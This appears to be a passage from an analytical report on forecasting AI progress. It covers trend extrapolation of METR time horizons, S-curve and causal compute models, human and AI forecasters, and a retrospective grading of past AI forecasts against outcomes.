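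These errors are in logarithms, so they multiply in ordinary units. As an invented example, suppose that one-year forecasts of the time horizon are typically wrong by a factor of two when they use seven years of data. Three-year forecasts using the same data would then typically be wrong by a factor of 3.8. With equally large shocks but only two years of data, three-year forecasts would typically be wrong by a factor of 5.9.

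Even that is too optimistic, because the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.5 for seven years of data. The correction only works with more than three years of data. Two years are too few to say how wide the range should be.

AI is probably also harder to project than most technologies. Farmer and Lafond found larger shocks in technologies that improved faster. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year and DNA sequencing costs by about 57%, but the shocks to sequencing were more than three times as large. With seven years of data, the typical three-year error would be a factor of 1.6 for transistors and 5.6 for sequencing. AI time horizons have grown faster than either cost fell.

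The formula's most important omission is that it allows for error in estimating the drift but assumes the drift itself never changes. If the doubling time moves from seven months to four just after the forecast, the three-year result is wrong by a factor of 14, however much data the forecaster had. Trends did break in Farmer and Lafond's data, and the forecasts still held up reasonably well across the 53 technologies as a whole. But an early-warning body watches only one technology, so it can't rely on errors averaging out across many.

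Surprises tend to run in the same direction for several years. If half of each year's surprise carries over into the next year's change, the three-year error with seven years of data rises from 1.9 to 2.4 times the one-year error. The formula also treats the latest measurement as exact, although a METR horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond tested their method on costs, not capabilities, and left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen.

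Forecasters could try to detect a change of trend early and switch to the new one. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such changes on simulated index scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also signalled a change in 38% of simulations in which the pace had stayed the same. A body that switched trends at every signal would often be wrong, so it would do better to publish the projections from the long and short records side by side until the evidence favours one.

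### The shape of the curve

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. If progress runs into limits, it may follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. If each advance speeds up the next, growth may be faster than exponential. In the table, all three curves start at 16 hours with a doubling time of seven months.

| Curve | After one year | After three years |
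|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 51 hours | 365 hours |
| Exponential | 53 hours | 565 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 55 hours | 1,850 hours |

After one year, the three curves differ by far too little for METR to detect, but after three years the highest result is five times the lowest. All three curves can therefore fit past data well, without the data showing which three-year projection is right.

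METR's original analysis found that an exponential fitted the horizons better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani replied in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that an S-curve also fits. They used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. On their best S-curve, growth stopped speeding up on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential.

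This comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve by minimising errors in the horizons themselves, which gives most weight to the few recent models with long horizons. METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every model similar weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two fits hard to compare. They also had no later data to test either fit.

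Later data contradict the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice the value it has when growth stops speeding up. GPT-5, which came out two months after that date, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be about four and a half hours at most. By April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 17.4 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 8.5 hours. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

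Ge and colleagues used the curve to show how fragile the exponential trend is, not to make a forecast. Their other model makes a better case for this. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and its training in reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several S-curves grows roughly exponentially at first, slows each time one of the technologies matures, and flattens after the last one does. On this view, the exponential trend lasted because reasoning arrived as gains from larger base models were fading, not because of an underlying law.

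Their fit put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026. The capability index has kept rising since then, so if reasoning is maturing, something else has made up for it. But the objection still applies to any projection for 2029, which must assume either that present methods will yield three more years of fast progress or that somebody will invent new ones in time.

Other forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios, expect doubling times to get shorter, partly because AI speeds up AI research. These projections are extremely sensitive to their starting point. If the first doubling takes four months instead of seven, and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, three years contain almost 22 doublings. The horizon would then be about 30,000 working years, and four months later the formula would reach infinity. The formula may describe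 a short period of acceleration, but a three-year projection also needs to include some limit, such as the supply of chips.

### The capability index in October 2028

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues published a three-year projection of their own capability index. The best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three years at that pace add 1.65 units, about twice the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Adding this to GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives 4.3 for October 2028, though the paper's projection is around 4.4.

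They then converted the score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These figures are easy to misread. Their conversion formula is:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58)

At the lower end of the interval, growth of 0.45 units a year gives a score of 4.0 and a horizon of about 440 hours, which equals 2.6 weeks only if a week has 168 hours. The upper end relies on the same conversion. METR's horizons count working time, so in 40-hour weeks the interval runs from 11 weeks to about two and a half years. The central figure of four months doesn't match either conversion, since a score of 4.3 gives about 1,330 hours, which is eight 168-hour weeks or 33 40-hour weeks. The projection is therefore for tasks that take about eight months of working time.

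The interval is also too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in the average pace. It leaves out errors in the conversion formula, which Ho and colleagues fitted to models with horizons of at most a few hours. It also leaves out changes of pace like the one in April 2024, when growth in their data rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Three years at the newer pace would give a score of 4.7 and a horizon of about three working years.

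Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They warn that it could be too high if computing power grows more slowly, or too low if AI helps with research. They also found that the same method, applied in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The projection for 2028 looks too low so far, since in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of even the faster trend of the reasoning models.

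### Modelling the causes

A causal model projects the things that drive progress and calculates the result from them. Ho and colleagues also provide a simple one:

score = k × log(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family differ in size but share the same training method. On average, ten times as much compute added 0.39 units. Better algorithms added about 0.30 units a year with compute held constant.

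With training compute growing five-fold a year, compute adds 0.27 units a year and algorithms add 0.30, for a total of 0.57. This is close to the observed 0.55, but it does not confirm the model, because b is whatever progress compute leaves unexplained. The model is useful because, unlike a trend, it lets us estimate the effect of a change in compute growth or algorithmic progress. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales, the total would fall to 0.45 units a year, and three years would bring as much progress as 2.4 years at the old pace. If compute growth stayed the same but AI's help made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the total would rise to about 1.0, and three years would bring as much progress as 5.4 years at the old pace.

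The answers depend on k, which is very uncertain. Judging by the Llama 3.1 models rather than the Llama 2 models, compute seems to matter much less and algorithms much more. Across the model families, the estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given score ranges from none to 50-fold. The formula also assumes that an algorithm helps small and large models equally, an assumption Ho and colleagues could not test.

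In other fields, causal models have not beaten simple trends by much. Under Wright's law, a technology gets cheaper by a fixed percentage each time its total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than those from plain trends over time. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction. This is probably because production mostly grew at a steady rate, so both methods extended much the same trend.

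A causal model should do better when an input is about to leave its trend. That is likely for AI before 2029, since training compute cannot keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. But someone still has to project the inputs, and people disagree about those too. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, compared Epoch AI's assumptions for such a model with the answers of participants in a forecasting tournament. Epoch AI assumed spending would grow by 34–91% a year. The superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on mostly geopolitical questions, expected 6–11%. Over three years, spending would grow at least 2.4-fold at Epoch AI's rates and at most 1.4-fold at the superforecasters' rates, so the two groups would have produced very different dates even with identical equations.

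### Pooling human judgement

People can consider things that no formula includes, such as a rumour about a failed training run or a change of government. To pool their judgements, an organiser asks many people for a probability and usually takes the median. Prediction markets also pool judgements, but through prices, since people who disagree with the current price can bet against it.

Pooling forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel. If ten people make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is about a third of one person's. But if all ten have studied the same METR graph, they share its errors, and asking more people does not help. Adding weak forecasters can also make the pooled forecast worse. In Metaculus's summer 2026 forecasting tournament, a team of the ten best AI forecasters did almost as well as a team of professionals, while a team of all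 274 did much worse.

Pooled forecasts generally have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four platforms, looking from hours to years ahead. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

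*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that success on short-term questions may not carry over to a three-year forecast. Someone who predicts next month's events can learn from hundreds of mistakes within a few years, but a three-year forecast takes three years to check. Because most things change little in a month, forecasters who practice on short-term questions may also learn to expect less change than people around them do. This habit makes three-year forecasts too low when an indicator doubles every few months.

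Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same level of AI in different ways can move the experts' median date by 10 to 15 years. A shift that large would make a three-year forecast useless. An early-warning body would have to name the test, the score and the deadline, and accept that such a narrow question covers only part of what the body wants to know.

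### AI systems as forecasters

Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions and update the answers every day. It is usually a language model inside a program that searches for news, splits the question into parts, makes several forecasts and combines them.

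On short-term questions, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best people. Metaculus gives the same questions to a team of AI systems and ten professional forecasters. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by 100. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20, roughly what it would get for saying 57% whenever the professionals correctly said 70%. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. However, professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

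ForecastBench, a rival test, mixes questions about statistics such as share prices with questions from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so a real gap between them and superforecasters is quite possible.

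The human forecasts in this comparison are a weak baseline. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone, although they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own 2024 baseline is becoming less reliable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

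A more important objection for three-year forecasts is that AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, and one older model's forecasts followed the prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026) reanalysed the results for 527 forecasters in August and found that none had reliably beaten the price, not even Cassi's system or the superforecasters. An AI that repeats the market price can get an excellent score. But few markets cover what AI will be able to do in 2029, so an AI forecasting those capabilities would have no good price to copy.

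Metaculus's tournaments are a better test of independent judgement, and their results weaken this objection for short-term questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models now come close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the rankings support his view, as AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August.

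None of these results covers three years. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all had answers within about five months. Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, a habit that worries critics of human forecasters. This is good advice for a tournament in which two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions end in "no", but it could cause a systematic error in a three-year forecast of AI.

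*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of such an error. It tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. On advances that came after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time about whether a described result would appear, no better than chance. When it had to give a date, its predictions were on average nine and a half months too late. It predicted that one finding about opioid drugs, which appeared in December 2025, would appear in November 2029.

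The error in the dates comes partly from how the researchers built the test. It contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a sensible forecaster, who expects some advances soon and others much later, would seem to predict dates that are too late. The yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because they also include false versions of the findings. But these can be very close to the true ones, and Wu and colleagues tested general models without the special programs that the best AI forecasters use.

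Forecasters seem to be especially bad at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. AI solved one of these famous open questions in mathematics by November. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander reports that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, while the same methods work well in other fields.

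Governments would also like to know what effect their actions would have, such as how much a limit on chip exports would delay a certain capability. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing the systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can replay the real world this way, so an AI that does well in the game may still be wrong about export limits, and a government would have no direct way to find out.

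## Long-range forecasts and what happened

Few AI forecasts were precise, covered three years or more, and can now be checked against what happened. Among those that meet all three criteria, AI mostly reached the predicted test scores before the forecast date, especially in mathematics. Developments that depended on factories, hospitals or roads more often took longer than forecast.

### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

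In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One, MATH, is a set of school competition problems for which the model must produce its own answer. Another, MMLU, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether models could recognise actions in videos and images altered to fool them.

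The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, and at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. On 30 June 2022, Google published a model that scored 50.3%, so progress that the forecasters had expected to take almost four years took ten months. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57% in 2022, and the best model scored 68%. Models improved somewhat faster than forecast on the videos but somewhat slower on the altered images, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

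Google's result came out on the day the 2022 question closed, so the size of the one-year forecast's error is partly luck. The four-year forecast would have been off by about three years even if Google had published slightly later.

Hypermind's entry form also limited how wide a range people could give, which made some of the forecasts too confident. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%. An outcome given those odds would not be a serious miss, but the best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023, three years early.

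A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a better starting point, which was how scores on other benchmarks had changed after publication. On one language test, LAMBADA, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who started from cases like that would at least have allowed for a sudden rise in scores.

Some forecasters did better once they had seen the first results. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a probability distribution for each of the June 2023 scores. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of its distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Metaculus forecasters did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. These forecasts were for only one year ahead, so they don't show that anyone had learned to forecast three years ahead.

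### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, then tried to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

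| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Only the Olympiad question comes close to three years. The MATH and MMLU questions asked about 2024, a little over two years ahead.

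The superforecasters struggled partly because they weren't following the field. In the first round, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Google's model had reached 50% at about the time they answered. They later raised their forecast, but the experts' forecast was still better.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

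The same people made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and experts expected 60 times as much. So they did not have a general habit of expecting too little change.

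### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly identical questions since 2016, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The combined forecast of the 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The previous year's survey put that date at 2060, and a forecast that moves 13 years between two surveys is not much use for planning.

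VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove mathematical theorems worth publishing in top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that in December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving such a problem. AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the result holds, it came 21 months after the December 2024 forecast, which had put such a solution about 30 years away.

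AI also advanced quickly in the rest of the field. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, AI alone could solve 90% of ordinary, well-defined research problems in any branch of mathematics. In a harder collection of 49 open problems, AI had solved five alone and another five with people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an expert forecast of 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, but models had reached 94% by September 2026.

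How surprised the researchers should have been depends on the probability they gave to the early years, which a median date doesn't show. Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs, each with a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median of 30 years would imply about a 4% chance within 21 months. On that assumption, the forecast was bad, but much less absurd than an error of 28 years suggests.

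### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published an essay that told the story of AI year by year up to 2026. It was a scenario, without probabilities. For *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" so far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and spent about an hour grading them:

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
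|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The predictions for later years were less accurate. Kokotajlo wrote those for 2024 more than a year before ChatGPT came out, but only five of the 16 were plainly wrong. The grades are one person's quick judgement, and some of the predictions are vague, such as "The hype is building".

Kokotajlo revisited the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models that check each other's work, and then agents that browse the web and run for long periods. All of these arrived roughly when he said. He also expected companies to develop agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

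His clearest mistake in expecting change too soon was predicting that new chip factories would end the chip shortage by 2024. Hardly any new factories that could make AI chips had opened by then. He also predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps, but now thinks he was probably wrong. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots in 2026, well below the real number. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, American limits on chip exports to China also came earlier than he predicted, in late 2022 rather than mid-2024.

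It is hard to say how much of this was skill. Kokotajlo says he worked out the obvious next step from the technology of the day and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. People still read the essay because it turned out well, and nobody has graded the other stories told about AI in 2021. The best way to judge the method is to look at scenarios that somebody chose to grade before knowing the outcome. One candidate is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AI as capable as people by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong.

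### Forecasts that were too fast

The oldest forecasts of AI predicted progress too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, wrote that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists this forecast with later ones, such as Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

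In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, though Hinton was not so far off about reading images. In January 2020 Google researchers reported software that matched or beat radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. But he was wrong about jobs, and hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists in 2021. A radiologist reads many kinds of scan, talks to other doctors and is responsible for mistakes, so good software for one kind of image replaces only a small part of the work.

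Self-driving cars followed a similar pattern. In August 2016 Ford announced that by 2021 it would mass-produce a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services. It never did, and in 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the company developing the technology for it. But Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. A forecaster would have been right to predict that cars would drive themselves somewhere by 2021, but wrong to predict that such cars would be common.

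### Projections of computing power

Kokotajlo's essay contains the best long-range compute forecast on record. He predicted that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-3, the best-known model when he wrote, had used about 3 × 10²³. Meta's Llama 3.1 used 3.8 × 10²⁵ in 2024.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did much worse. They forecast spending on compute for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050, and their answers implied the growth of 6–11% a year in Hadshar's comparison. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and training Grok 4 three years later took 25 times as many. Each dollar bought roughly 3.3 times as much compute by then, so spending on the largest run rose seven- or eightfold. The superforecasters' forecast implied a 1.4-fold rise at most. The experts started with higher forecasts and lowered them after talking to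 the superforecasters, so in this case the discussion made them less accurate.

By contrast, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked a third set of forecasts on 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had overestimated growth in computing power and underestimated benchmark scores. The two errors roughly cancelled, leaving no overall bias. But one of the compute measures was a list of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Some of the top machines had no graphics chips, so the error on that measure is very weak evidence about AI.

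Forecasts that use compute to predict when a capability will arrive have a further weakness, which is that errors in their parts can add up rather than average out. In 2020 Cotra built a model that combined the price of computing, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when AI would transform the economy. According to a commentator on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the model's largest error was in algorithmic progress, and several smaller errors happened to be in the same direction.

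### A test in hindsight

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a 50% time horizon of about five minutes, by METR's later measurement. Doubling every seven months for three years would multiply that by 35, to about three hours. In March 2026 the leading model was Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The projection was too low by a factor of four and fell below the low end of the interval.

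GPT-5's time horizon was just over two hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5's was almost five in November, so models passed three hours only four to seven months earlier than projected. A doubling time of four months would have given 43 hours, which is 3.6 times too high. A doubling time of about five months fits.

This test makes extrapolation look better than it was, because nobody could have extended this trend in 2023. METR published the time horizon measure and its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and that estimate already used data from two of the three years being forecast. A forecaster in 2023 would more likely have extended MMLU scores, which had little room left to rise because GPT-4 had already scored 86%.

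Even if the forecaster had had METR's measurements for 2019 to 2023, four yearly changes are so few that the variance of the forecast triples under the error formula in the previous section. A range that reflected this uncertainty would have run from well under an hour to several days or more. People also choose the time horizon for this exercise because it has followed a fairly steady trend, and leave out measures that jumped about or that everyone has forgotten.

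The same test on training compute gives the opposite error, an overestimate. Five-fold growth a year from GPT-4 would have led to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by March 2026, but the largest run on public record then, Grok 4's, used a fifth of that. Secrecy may explain some of the shortfall, but the AI Futures Project guesses in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. So the largest training runs probably grew more slowly than the trend over these three years while capability grew faster, because companies had found other uses for their chips, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Anyone who had forecast capability from training compute alone would have overestimated the compute and still underestimated the capability.

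### How much the record proves

These are the main cases, with the date of each forecast:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: computer chess champion | By 1968 | 1997 | Too fast |
| Hinton, 2016: software outperforms radiologists | By 2021, perhaps 2026 | Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021 | Too fast on jobs |
| Ford, 2016: mass-produced car without a steering wheel | 2021 | Abandoned | Too fast |
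| Hypermind, 2021: MATH score in June 2025 | Just over 50% | 50.3% in June 2022 | Too slow |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: largest training run in 2024 | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | At least 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About right |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: new factories end the chip shortage | 2024 | Shortage continued | Too fast |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | Happened | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022: spending on the largest run | Up 6–11% a year | Roughly doubled each year to 2025 | Too slow |
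| AI researchers, 2024: famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | Too slow |

The table has fewer independent cases than rows. Three of the four forecasts that were too slow concern mathematics, and in all three, most of the surprise came from language models that reason step by step. The forecasters made one mistake, underestimating how far such models would go, and it affected several questions.

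How good the 2022 tournament forecasts look depends heavily on whether the four AI outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about one chance in 32,000 of all four happening, and their forecasts would be indefensible. If a single cause drove all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely outcome. For the experts, the figures are one in 500 and up to 8.6%. The true chance is probably much nearer the higher figure in each case, which makes the superforecasters look poor and the experts only slightly unlucky.

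The choice of questions also affects whether forecasts appear too slow or too fast. Organisers like benchmarks because a computer can score them, and researchers usually publish a benchmark when current models do badly on it. A list of such questions will therefore show forecasts that were much too slow whenever AI does well. A list of famous predictions will tend to show forecasts that were too fast, since people remember the bold ones. AI Forecast Ledger, which collects the "loudest" predictions, counts four of its five settled cases as misses, and all four predicted faster progress than occurred. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions deliberately includes only predictions that were wrong.

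An early-warning body should expect capability on well-defined tasks to arrive sooner than a typical panel says, and be more skeptical of dates forecast for factories and professions. But it shouldn't subtract a fixed number of years from forecasts, because the errors ranged from a few months for the time horizon to three years for MATH and apparently 28 for the Millennium problems. Chatbot use also grew faster than Kokotajlo forecast, even though wide adoption is supposed to lag behind capability. Giving more probability to very early dates would be safer than moving the central estimate.

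The body also cannot rely on the people who have been most accurate so far to forecast the more distant future. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' beliefs about the risks up to 2100. The next large batch of its questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

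## One-year and two-year forecasts and what happened

Forecasts for one or two years ahead are easier to judge than long-range ones, because people make far more of them and the results come quickly. At the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely predicted 2025 benchmark scores fairly well. Most forecasts for 2026 were too low, and so were most forecasts of AI companies' revenue in both years.

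### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In December 2024 the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, opened a survey on what would happen by the end of 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results. About half of the questions asked for the best scores on five benchmarks:

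| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

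About a third of the participants answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The table gives the starting scores after that announcement. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it combined forecasts made before and after the jump, so some of the accuracy was luck.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some participants thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was seven points too high. All the models Epoch AI had run on that test had together solved 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required one model to solve more than all of them combined.

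The worst miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth factor of 3.4 to that would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains at most half of the error. Participants overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the outcome was about 0.6%.

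Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 65% chance for models acting autonomously, 60% for cyberattacks and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. An early-warning body that ties its questions to a company's risk categories could lose questions in the same way.

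### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people regularly since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For most quantities, members give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

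Three of the panel's forecasts already look too low:

| Quantity | When asked | Median expert forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

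On FrontierMath, only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. The median member of the public expected 50%.

The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 33% on so few problems is compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. The four best earlier models had each solved very few, but together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was still wrong, since the question was about the score.

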